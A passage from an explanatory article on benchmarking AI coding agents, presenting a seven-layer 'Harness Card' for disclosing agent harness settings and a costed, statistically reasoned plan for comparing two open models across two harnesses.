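Gains can therefore carry over, but they are often smaller on new tasks than on the tuning tasks. A fair comparison of models should use harnesses that nobody tuned on the test tasks, or give every model the same amount of harness tuning on separate tasks.

### The Harness Card

Zhang and colleagues propose publishing every agent score with a Harness Card, which describes the harness in seven layers. The examples are from the card for their own full harness.

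| Layer | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Container, file and network access, limits on time and steps | Docker, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tool | Tools, their formats and error messages | Task-relevant tools, structured errors |
| Context | Window limit, compaction, retrieval, memory | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps |
| Scheduling | Loop, retries, delegation, stopping rule | Three retries, return to an earlier state |
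| Observability | What the logs contain | Full traces, ten saved states |
| Verification | Checks on outputs and on the final result | Self-checks, detection of repeated actions |
| Governance | Permissions, secrets, human approval | List of allowed tools |

The card would have shown many of the differences behind the score gaps in this field, such as Pi's missing time limit on shell commands. But the required fields don't include the harness version, the limit on a single response, the model's reasoning setting or the server that ran it. For example, the example card leaves out the team's cap of 4,096 tokens per response. Memory limits belong on the card too. Anthropic found that a brief spike in memory use can shut down a container with no spare memory, ending an attempt that might have succeeded.

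The smallest design they accept as valid for separating model effects from harness effects runs two models in each of two harnesses. The task order, environment, scorer, model settings and stopping rules must stay the same, and the harnesses must differ in a way that could affect results, such as how they manage context or report errors. Two harnesses are enough to show that the gap between the models depends on the harness, but not that a ranking would hold in a third.

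### A plan for comparing two open models

Suppose a small team wants to compare two open models for coding. It could run each model in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, which have public code and differ in their tools and context management. For a Direct baseline, it could add reasoning questions, perhaps from the 668 in Humanity's Last Exam that Zhai and colleagues verified without changes. The team would run each system twice.

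| Part | Tasks | Systems | Runs | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 300 | 2 models × 2 harnesses | 2 | 2,400 |
| Reasoning | 200 | 2 models × (2 harnesses + Direct) | 2 | 2,400 |

Liu and Han report average costs of 0.14 to 3.67 yuan per attempt for open models. At those rates, the coding part would cost about 340 to 8,800 yuan.

Before the main runs, the team tries every agent on 20 other tasks and reads all the logs. It checks that the reference solutions pass, that empty patches fail, and that both harnesses can submit their work. If the models solve nearly everything or nearly nothing, it needs different tasks. The team then freezes all versions and settings, writes down how it will analyse the results, and alternates between agents during the runs so that a server problem doesn't affect only one agent.

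How small a gap could this detect? At the flip rates for hard tasks, 26% for a change of model and 13% for a rerun, about half of the flips between two models are rerun noise, which a second run cuts in half. The other half comes from models being good at different tasks, and more runs don't reduce it. For two models in one harness, this gives

2.8 × √((0.13 + 0.13/2) / 300) ≈ 7 points

A third run of every agent would lower this only to 6.7 points. For the same money, the team could add 150 tasks and lower it to 5.8, so adding tasks is the better option.

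Imagine these coding scores, averaged over both runs:

| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 61% | 58% |
| Model B | 59% | 59% |

The leader changes with the harness, but A's lead shifts by only 3 points. Rerun noise alone gives that shift a standard error of about 2 points, so the reversal could easily be chance. Averaged over the harnesses, A leads by half a point, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 5. The team should report that it found no reliable difference, and could reasonably choose the cheaper model.

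If A beats B on the reasoning questions in Direct mode but not in either harness, A may know more but use tools less well. If both models do better in Direct mode, the team shouldn't use these harnesses for reasoning questions.

The team should publish:

- a Harness Card for each harness, with the missing fields added, and the code for the adapters
- the exact model weights, server software and model settings
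- the list of tasks, the analysis plan, and any tuning or changes made after the trial
- the score of every run, with the number of flips and of crashed or unscored attempts
- the scorer's error rates for each agent, from a hand-checked sample of passes and failures
- tokens, money and time per solved task, including failed attempts
- the record of every attempt, with restricted access to any that would reveal answers
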